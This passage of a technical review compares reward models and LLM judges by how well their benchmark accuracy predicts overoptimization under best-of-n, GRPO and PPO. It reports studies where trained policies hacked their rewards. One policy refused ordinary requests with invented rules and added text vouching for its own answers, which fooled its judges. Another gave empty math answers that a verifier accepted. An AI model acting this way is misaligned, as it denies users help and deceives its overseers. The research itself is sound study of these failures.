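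The reasoning judge's advantage did not last. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy trained with it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501, which is overoptimization. At step 460, the policy trained with the original Qwen3 reasoning judge had a slightly higher gold rating, 542, but it had been behind ten steps earlier, so the final lead means little.

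Larger judges helped too, even when they were larger than the policy. In a fit to all 16 runs, with each run scored by the average of its five best snapshots, doubling the judge's size went with a gain of 136 points for direct-verdict judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies peaked sooner with a reasoning judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130, possibly because a more capable policy finds the judge's weaknesses faster.

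The experiment can't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse rewards, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold judge may also favor the same responses as the direct-verdict judges, which would be a further problem, because it too is a direct-verdict Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

As a check, the researchers used a larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the direct-verdict judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%). The researchers call this inconclusive, but it conflicts with the gold ratings, which imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in the two settings, or roughly 60 wins in 80. Much of the lead therefore seems specific to the gold judge.

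A policy could also get high gold ratings while writing repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-verdict judge's best policy began with the same line. A person reading many of them would notice, but the gold judge can't detect this repetition because it compares only one pair at a time.

### Reasoning judges that learned from the gold judge's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found what looks like the opposite. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. The direct-verdict judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and were then trained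 with GRPO to match its scores.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, using GRPO without a KL penalty for up to 1,200 steps. Every direct-verdict judge led to overoptimization. The policies' rewards approached the maximum while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

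The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and add text vouching for its own answer. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to guard against the tactic.

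The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It had hacked its reward, but the gold score didn't show this because the gold judge also overrated its answers.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not separate the judges that led to falling gold scores from those that led to rising ones. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

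| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct verdict, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
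| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The gold score fell when the policy was trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, but not with a judge whose agreement was almost four points lower. For the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, distillation added less than one point of agreement but reversed the outcome. Agreement predicted the gold score better when the researchers varied the length of the reasoning. Judges that reasoned for about 40, 200 and 980 tokens had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and their policies' gold scores improved in the same order.

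### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when we compare reasoning judges trained in similar ways. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs without any reasoning from the gold judge, which produced none. The closest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' study is the reasoning judge trained without distillation, which also led to overoptimization. Both studies therefore show that a policy can still exploit an accurate reasoning judge that was rewarded only for its final verdicts or scores.

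The studies also used different gold judges, and in each study the judges that resembled the gold judge did best: direct-verdict Qwen3 judges under a direct-verdict Qwen3 gold judge, and distilled reasoning judges under the reasoning model whose reasoning they were trained on. Distillation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses. If so, a policy that exploited the distilled judge's weaknesses would also score well with the gold judge, while a policy that exploited some other judge's weaknesses would score poorly.

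The studies also differed in how much they optimized the policy. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy for 460 steps, during which it generated about 177,000 responses, while Liu and colleagues trained for 1,200 steps, which required at least 1.2 million. The rapid rise in gold score that Liu and colleagues observed began only after step 700, so a run that stopped earlier would have missed both the rise and the deceptive outputs that probably caused it. The difference in tasks, creative writing versus general instructions, may also matter.

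Neither study had people rate the trained policies. Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing their gold judge with the Qwen3 model it came from, on stories from early and late in training. If the two agreed more on the late stories, the gold judge's verdicts might be reflecting preferences inherited from Qwen3, which the direct-verdict judges could share. Human ratings of the same stories would be more expensive but would address the question directly.

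### A gold judge that shares the proxy's biases

A bias that the proxy shares with the gold judge makes the proxy look more accurate and more robust than it is. Suppose the gold score is true quality plus a bias, and the proxy score is the gold score plus its own error. Suppose also that quality, bias and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2, 1 and 1. The arcsine formula for independent errors then implies that the gold judge ranks 80% of pairs correctly and agrees with the proxy on 83%. The variances are invented, but the percentages are close to those that Raychev and colleagues measured.

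Under optimization, 75% of the gain in proxy score would also appear in the gold score, but only 50% would be a gain in true quality. The gold judge would overstate the improvement by half, and the error would not be detectable from its scores. The policy still improves in this example, but if the shared bias favors poor responses, as it did with the unjustified refusals, the gold score can rise while quality falls.

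*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by the growth in the gap between a training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove this growth. That is true if the judge is equally generous to every response, but not if its weakness affects only certain responses, because the policy can learn to produce more of them and so change the gap.

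*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found such a growing bias in medical question answering. Two judges graded the trained policy against criteria written by physicians. It scored 8.2 points lower than the untrained model under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training judge, and 28.1 points lower under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an outside judge. The share of criteria that Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% in each of three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro isn't necessarily right in every such case, but a constant difference in strictness could not explain the increase.

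*Autorubric* (2026) gives a milder example. When the same Gemini model provided the reward and evaluated the result, training appeared to raise the average score by 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the evaluator, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. The second evaluation also used newly sampled responses, so the change of evaluator may not account for the whole difference.

An evaluator from another model family is therefore better than one from the same family, and evaluators from several families are better still. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. This helps to the extent that the models have different weaknesses. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1, but both are OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether a mixed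 panel would have accepted those refusals.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better of two answers because of a superficial feature, such as bullet points. This counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained with this judge may learn to add bullet points instead of improving its answers.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as the reason two judges with nearly the same benchmark scores had very different effects in training. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B, a specialized generative judge, scored 88.5%. They were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and both policies' rewards rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

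The researchers then had Gemini-3-Pro check the judges' reasoning against reference explanations. The share of correct verdicts whose reasoning didn't match the reference, which they call "spurious correctness", was 37% to 62% for RRM-32B, depending on the benchmark, and 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

The measure has weaknesses. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches, so a judge whose reasoning resembles Gemini's has an advantage, and Gemini-3-Pro itself had by far the lowest rates (2% to 6%). A judge's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its verdict. And comparing two judges from different developers can't show that spurious correctness caused the collapse, because the judges differ in too many other ways.

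Spurious correctness may explain why some reasoning judges performed poorly. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward only for correct verdicts, its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the three benchmarks, but its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned from the same kind of reward and may have picked up shortcuts that worked on human-written stories but failed on the policy's. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility but did not test it. Lai and colleagues also found no consistent increase in spurious correctness for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

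Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge only when both its verdict and its explanation were right. This lowered its spurious correctness, and they report that policies trained with the resulting judges were better. The 14-billion-parameter version was also four points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the judge rewarded for verdicts alone, so higher accuracy may partly explain the better policies.

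*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes a similar reward for judges and reports a 7% improvement in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2. A policy that refused ordinary requests scored almost 90% on the same test, so it is worth reading the outputs before trusting the gain.

### Verifiers in mathematics

A biased gold judge is less of a problem in mathematics, where the answers are known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers by precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that they accept).

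Verifiers that follow hand-written rules had a precision of at least 99%, but they rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. The simplest of three such verifiers rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model. The other two rejected 5% or 6% on three datasets and 12% to 14% on a fourth, the hardest.

To recover these answers, the researchers had a language model recheck everything the rules rejected. They tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B both without further training and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. They also tested two verifiers from other developers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B. All but xVerify-3B produce reasoning before a verdict. The researchers used each combination of rules and model to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO.

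| Model added to the rules | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Exploited in training? | Best average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | No | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | No | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | Yes | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | No | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | No | Not reported |

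Fine-tuning made the first model more accurate but less robust. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The policy had learned to give nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The 55.6 in the table is from the best checkpoint, before the collapse.

Huang and colleagues rightly conclude that a verifier's accuracy does not necessarily reflect its resistance to hacking, but their results don't show that more accurate verifiers are generally easier to exploit. General-verifier and xVerify-3B were the most accurate of the four verifiers, and the policy exploited neither. On two further training sets, general-verifier again produced better policies than the rules alone, while the fine-tuned verifier produced worse ones. In mathematics, the scores were 60.6 with general-verifier,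 58.7 with the rules alone and 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier. In general science, they were 45.0, 41.4 and 35.9. Fine-tuning for verification is not the whole cause of the exploitation either, because the developers of general-verifier and xVerify-3B had also trained them for this task.

The accuracy test missed the exploit because it contained only genuine attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of nonsensical or manipulative answer on each verifier. Averaged over the six kinds they highlight, the fine-tuned verifier, which the policy had exploited, accepted 22%, only slightly more than its original version at 18%. General-verifier accepted 14% and xVerify-3B 0.4%. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original model's flaws, so a stronger policy might have exploited that model too.

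They recommend verifiers like xVerify-3B, which output a verdict directly and so have no written reasoning for an answer to manipulate. In training, the reward from xVerify-3B stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. This agrees with Raychev and colleagues' result but conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues, whose direct-verdict judges all led to overoptimization. However, checking an answer against a reference is a much narrower task than judging an essay, and only one direct-verdict verifier was used as a reward in training.

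Accuracy also counts a verifier's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally, although they affect training differently. Rejecting a correct answer withholds a reward, which can limit learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit. When the verifier accepts a bad answer, the policy is rewarded for it and can learn to repeat it.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides an example, and it is also the clearest case in which accuracy did predict the outcome. The researchers trained a model to operate a smartphone, using GRPO and four different sources of reward:

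| Source of reward | Accuracy | Best success rate on easy tasks | Success rate on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Success rates follow the same order as accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision and trained a slightly better policy. With only four sources of reward, the match could be luck, and the rule-based checker may have had an advantage if the final evaluation used the same rules. The judges also assessed whether the model had completed a definite task, which leaves less room for persuasive but empty responses than open-ended writing does.

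### Graders that apply a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each question with a weight for each criterion. If z_k is 1 when the judge considers criterion k met and 0 otherwise, and w_k is its weight, the reward is

r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0).

A rubric divides one vague judgment into several narrower ones, but the judge can still get each of these wrong.

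Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the form of the judge's answer affects its accuracy and the policy it trains. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They measured the judges' accuracy on responses that the policies wrote during training, which avoids a common weakness of benchmarks, that their responses come from other models. They treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct judgment.

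With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false lowered accuracy in all four settings, but the resulting policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings gave fewer responses the same reward, which fits the theory of Razin and colleagues that low reward variance slows learning. But the gains were at most about 3 points out of 100, and the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as the judge.

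Accuracy matched usefulness for training more closely in a second comparison, where Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the judge's verdict and written critique. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. With the weaker judge, it was best or tied for best in all eight. The researchers suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict, which would fit the results of Raychev and colleagues.

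That explanation is incomplete, because verdict-first and verdict-only judges both decide without first writing a critique. If critiques were the whole problem, both formats should have helped equally, but the verdict-only format was best in just three of the 16 comparisons. The difference must come from the wording of the instructions, chance, or some other effect of asking for an explanation.

In two other experiments, a larger or more accurate judge wasn't always more useful as a reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a compact judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained a better policy than a larger generative judge did. Larger versions of the compact judge tended to give the policy's responses nearly identical rewards, so GRPO had little signal to learn from. The researchers therefore chose their judge by how well the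 policy it trained performed instead of by the judge's accuracy. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a 32-billion-parameter judge competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with Claude Sonnet, which tended to reward longer responses.

Developers still often choose a grader by a static test, because training a policy with every candidate is expensive. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its grader by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, then used that grader in all its training runs. Using reference models from three developers reduces the risk of a shared bias. But the test used only 40 responses from the policy before training, so it would probably miss an exploit that appears in 1% of responses.

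## How should test responses be chosen so that the score tracks overoptimization?

Test scores track overoptimization better when the correct and incorrect responses look alike, come from many language models and are compared several at a time. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Kim and colleagues built 16 tests from the same problems and found that they ranged from predicting almost nothing to predicting best-of-n results very well. The evidence is weaker for PPO, where labeling more responses per prompt may not be worthwhile.

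### RewardMATH

Each mathematics example in RewardBench pairs a human-written solution with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF training. People tend to skip steps that language models write out. For a problem that asks for the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube, the human solution takes two lines, while GPT-4's takes eight numbered steps. A reward model that scored answers only by brevity would get this pair right.

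*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the RewardMATH benchmark to remove this cue. Each of its 483 problems has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote with the steps written out, and nine incorrect solutions from various models. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on models for mathematics, contrasts scores above 95% on the RewardBench pairs with RewardMATH scores, which are about 30% or lower for most reward models. Part of that drop comes from the format, since chance accuracy is 50% on pairs and 10% on RewardMATH.

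The reward models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model, ranked near the top on the RewardBench pairs, but on RewardMATH it fell below the model that had ranked last on those pairs. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that reward models with higher RewardMATH scores trained better policies and showed less collapse in gold reward under best-of-n, while scores on the RewardBench pairs had almost no relationship with either outcome.

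RewardMATH changed the style of the correct solutions and the source and number of the wrong ones at the same time, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered. Some later users have also dropped the multiple wrong solutions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) picked one of the nine at random for each problem, which reduces the benchmark to ordinary pairs.

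### The degree of overoptimization

To compare test designs, Kim and colleagues needed a single number for how badly each reward model fails under optimization. They used two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a mathematics specialist. They sampled 1,024 solutions from each policy to every problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and ran best-of-n with 14 public reward models. Nine of these give each solution one score. The other five are process reward models, which score every step. The researchers combined the step scores with a geometric mean so that long solutions would not automatically score lower.

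They then fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, R(x) = x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. With f as the fitted curve for the gold reward model and g as the one for the proxy, the degree of overoptimization is

γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

with both integrals running from x = 0 to the largest x tested, which is 2.44 for n = 1,024. A γ of 0 means that the two curves coincide. One version, γ_gold, uses the process reward model that did best in best-of-64 as the gold standard. The other, γ_oracle, uses the correctness of the final answer.

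This definition can describe two quantities. If g is the proxy's score and f is the gold reward of the responses the proxy selects, γ measures the gap between proxy and gold reward. If f and g are both gold rewards, f for responses selected by the gold model and g for responses selected by the proxy, γ measures the quality lost by selecting with the proxy, much like policy regret.

The difference matters for reward models A and B, the invented pair with gold curves x(1.4 − 0.4x) and x(0.6 − 0.1x). Suppose their proxy scores follow x(1.4 − 0.086x) and x(0.6 − 0.061x), which reach the same final values as before (2.90 and 1.10). Suppose also that selecting by gold reward would give x(1.5 − 0.279x).

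| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the gold curve, proxy selecting | 2.23 | 1.30 |
| Area under the proxy's own score curve | 3.74 | 1.49 |
| Area under the gold curve, gold model selecting | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| γ as proxy–gold gap | (3.74 − 2.23)/2.23 = 0.68 | (1.49 − 1.30)/1.30 = 0.15 |
| γ as lost quality | (3.11 − 2.23)/3.11 = 0.28 | (3.11 − 1.30)/3.11 = 0.58 |

Reward model B looks far better if γ is the gap, and A looks better if γ is lost quality.

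The published values fit lost quality much better. If γ measures lost quality, a reward model that selects no better than chance would have a γ of 1, and the two weakest reward models have a γ_oracle of 0.97 and 0.99 with the Mistral policy. Their gold curves would be nearly flat, so if γ were the gap, dividing by the area under them would give very large values. The paper's appendix also describes plotting the gold reward of the responses that the proxy selects. Kim and colleagues present γ as a measure of overoptimization, but a test that tracks it probably identifies reward models that select good answers, and these are not necessarily the ones whose scores stay accurate under optimization.

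### Sixteen ways to build a test

Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 solutions, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict γ with less compute. Their 16 designs all use the MATH500 problems and differ only in the responses and the scoring. The tables show r² between the test score and γ_oracle for the Mistral policy. The first table covers the eight designs with one correct and one incorrect solution.

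| Source of the incorrect solution | Correct solution written by a person | Correct solution rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| A random choice from about a dozen models | 0.25 | 0.82 |

RewardBench uses the top left design, whose score is almost unrelated to γ. Rewriting the correct solution and drawing the incorrect one from varied models raises r² to 0.82 while keeping a single pair per problem.

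The other eight designs use several responses. "Accuracy" here gives credit only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one. "Pairwise average" is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Accuracy | Pairwise average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | 0.21 | – |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from random models | 0.92 | – |
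| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from random models | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | – | 0.41 |
| 1 from GPT-4o in 3 styles | 3 from random models | – | 0.68 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The 0.85 may be mislabeled. The scores behind it are as low as 24%, whereas guessing would give a pairwise average of 50%. The scores look more like mean reciprocal ranks, a second metric RewardMATH used.

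These r² values are imprecise because they are based on only 14 reward models. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.94 for an r² of 0.82, and an upper limit of about 0.4 for an r² of 0.03. The RewardBench design is therefore clearly worse than the best designs, but 14 models are too few to rank designs with r² values of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.94. Results for the Llama policy follow much the same pattern, with r² rising from 0.01 for the RewardBench design to 0.84 for the design that compares three random correct solutions with three random incorrect ones.

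### Length and style cues

The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. Kim and colleagues identify this difference as one reason the human-written designs fail.

Two reward models show how misleading the cue can be:

| Test or outcome | Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution against GPT-4 without RLHF | 95.1% | 66.4% |
| Rewritten solution against GPT-4 without RLHF | 20.2% | 65.2% |
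| Rewritten solution against a random model | 50.6% | 88.9% |
| Correct answers in best-of-64, Mistral policy | 26.2% | 52.8% |

Rewriting the correct solutions while keeping their answers correct lowered the Oasst model's score by 75 points. With the style cue mostly gone, the model scored at chance, and it ranked last of the 14 models in best-of-64 sampling. The Qwen model had a mediocre score on the RewardBench design but was second best at selecting correct answers.

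Rewriting alone wasn't enough, because the solutions from GPT-4 without RLHF still differed noticeably in length from GPT-4o's. Drawing the incorrect solutions from a mix of models brought their length distribution close to that of the correct ones. A developer can compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses before running any reward model. A stricter check would be to score the test with a rule based only on length and confirm that it does no better than chance.

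### Varied sources and several comparisons

A language model tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so a test that takes all its wrong solutions from one model mostly measures whether a reward model can spot that model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o's rewritten solutions as the correct ones and tried four models, one at a time, as the only source of wrong solutions. The r² values ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. A random mix of sources gave 0.82, as did a second draw with a different random seed.

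Collecting several wrong solutions works better than rewording one. Wrong solutions from three models gave an r² of 0.92, while one wrong solution written in three styles gave 0.21. The reworded solutions all contain the same mistake, and the researchers' measure of variety, based on how differently an embedding model represents the texts, was almost five times higher for the solutions from three models. Length differences between the styles do not explain the poor result, because comparing only solutions in the same style lowered r² from 0.41 to 0.34.

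That result counts against RM-Bench and its three styles, but Kim and colleagues tested the average over all nine comparisons in their own reproduction of the benchmark, not the "hard" comparisons alone. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, compared hard accuracy for mathematics and safety with the performance of trained policies and found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Style variations may therefore help identify reward models with a style bias, even if they do little to show which mathematical errors a reward model misses.

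Using several wrong responses also brings the test closer to best-of-n, where one overrated wrong solution is enough to make the selected answer wrong. It also widens the gap between reward models. InternLM2-7B scored 75.1% against one wrong solution and 37.3% against nine, while ArmoRM scored 67.5% and 20.5%. In best-of-64 with the Mistral policy, InternLM2-7B selected correct answers for 46.0% of the problems and ArmoRM for 37.8%.

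### How much of the fit is built in?

Kim and colleagues argue that γ matters because it predicts downstream performance. For best-of-n on MATH500, this is close to true by construction, since they computed γ from best-of-n on the same problems with the same policies. Gaokao-math, 390 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, is a better test, and PPO is better still. The published scores give these r² values between γ_oracle and each outcome:

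| Outcome | Reward models | r² with γ_oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 on MATH500, Mistral policy | 14 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-64 on Gaokao-math, Mistral policy | 14 | 0.89 |
| PPO on MATH500, Mistral policy | 10 | 0.75 |
| PPO on MATH500, Llama policy | 9 | 0.82 |

An r² of 0.99 means that γ adds almost no information beyond best-of-64 accuracy, which requires one sixteenth as many samples. The high r² also supports interpreting γ as lost quality. The Gaokao result shows that the measure generalizes to new questions.

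The PPO results are encouraging because they involve a different optimizer and reward models from several families, but they are less certain. The researchers did not have the resources to run PPO with every reward model, and process reward models were hard to use with the Llama policy, whose output does not divide reliably into steps. The PPO policies trained from the Mistral model answered between 26.0% and 30.2% of the MATH500 problems correctly, a spread of only 21 problems, whereas best-of-64 results ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. Training used KL penalties of 0.05 and 0.08, so these runs may not have gone far enough to reveal severe hacking.

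The two versions of γ do not provide independent checks for the Llama policy. For 12 of the 13 proxies, the published γ_gold is 0.567 times γ_oracle, to within rounding. Separate measurements against a reward model and against correct answers would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, and the paper does not explain it.

### The best test for γ is not the best test for PPO

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test design only by how well it predicts γ. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO, while another design's r² for PPO exceeded 0.83. Across all 16 designs, a better fit to γ generally went with a better fit to PPO, but the trend reversed among the designs that fit γ best. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and recommend using γ to check a benchmark, not as the goal when designing one.

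The published scores show that the two figures match two ways of scoring the same set of three correct and three incorrect solutions from random models. Accuracy has an r² of 0.94 with γ_oracle and 0.74 with PPO. The pairwise average has an r² of 0.89 with γ_oracle and 0.83 with PPO.

Goodhart's law may not be needed to explain this. Suppose a wrong solution gets the top score, followed by the three correct ones and then the other two wrong ones. Best-of-n would return the wrong solution. Accuracy would be zero, but the pairwise average would be 67%, because six of the nine pairs of correct and wrong solutions are ranked correctly. PPO learns from all the responses it samples, so those six pairs still help it. Accuracy therefore resembles best-of-n, from which the researchers computed γ, while the pairwise average is closer to what PPO uses. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that PPO depends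 more on stable learning signals than on strict ranking.

The reversal could also be noise. With ten reward models, the 95% interval for an r² of 0.74 is roughly 0.26 to 0.93. Both scoring methods use the same reward models and policies, so the difference between them is less uncertain than this interval implies. But the difference is smaller for the other policy, Llama, where the published scores give an r² with PPO of 0.78 for accuracy and 0.82 for the pairwise average. A developer who plans to use PPO has a plausible reason to prefer the pairwise average, but not strong evidence.

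### Code and safety

To see whether the findings hold outside mathematics, Kim and colleagues built tests for code and safety. Each prompt had three good and three bad responses from several models, and a reward model's score was its average over pairwise comparisons. They compared nine reward models' scores on these tests with best-of-16 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different prompts.

In code, where unit tests determined which programs were correct, the new benchmark predicted the results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. In safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation in safety, so reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to select worse responses.

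The safety result is hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the test responses and judged the outcomes, and the outcome test had only 200 prompts. With nine reward models, a Spearman correlation needs to reach about 0.7 to be significant. Neither domain included PPO, so the evidence that these design rules help with reinforcement learning comes entirely from mathematics.

### Is it worth labeling more responses?

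In mathematics, labeling extra responses takes little effort because a program can check the answers. For open-ended questions, someone has to compare the responses. Wen and colleagues tested whether the extra work is worthwhile, using their ten reward models that differ only in the number of flipped training labels.

With two responses per prompt, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was 0.64 for both best-of-n and PPO. With five responses, correlations for various ranking metrics ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 for best-of-n and from 0.66 to 0.69 for PPO. The gain is small, but the results also varied less from one sample of responses to another. Expected calibration error, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, correlated only weakly with the drop ratio (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

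Five responses per prompt contain more information than two. But even when the total number of responses was held fixed, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew.

However, ranking the same total number of responses can take more comparisons when there are more per prompt. Ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, while ranking two takes one. Wen and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. More responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n, but the gains diminished quickly when the number of comparisons was small. For PPO, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage.

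These gains are smaller than those of Kim and colleagues, perhaps because random label flips don't bias a reward model toward a particular length or style. A varied set of wrong responses helps expose such biases, but Wen and colleagues' reward models had few of them.

### Which responses are most informative?

An obvious idea is to test the reward model on responses from the policy that it will train. Wen and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B, the policy they optimized, and with three other models:

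| Source of the test responses | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO, but the PPO results vary by about 0.04 from sample to sample, so their lead over RewardBench's mixed responses is within the noise. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. Their reward models differed in whose responses they were trained on, which makes the source of the test responses more important.

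The quality of the responses had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and drew the preferred and rejected ones from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted results under best-of-n when the preferred response was middling and the rejected one poor, and under PPO when the preferred response ranked high and the rejected one was middling. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model more often has to distinguish good responses from decent ones.

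This fits the theory that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage, and it suggests that a benchmark that compares good answers with obviously bad ones is poorly suited to PPO. But the most informative pairs are also the hardest to label, because people disagree most about responses of similar quality. In mathematics, a test based only on final answers cannot distinguish a good correct solution from a mediocre correct one.

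### Matching the prompts

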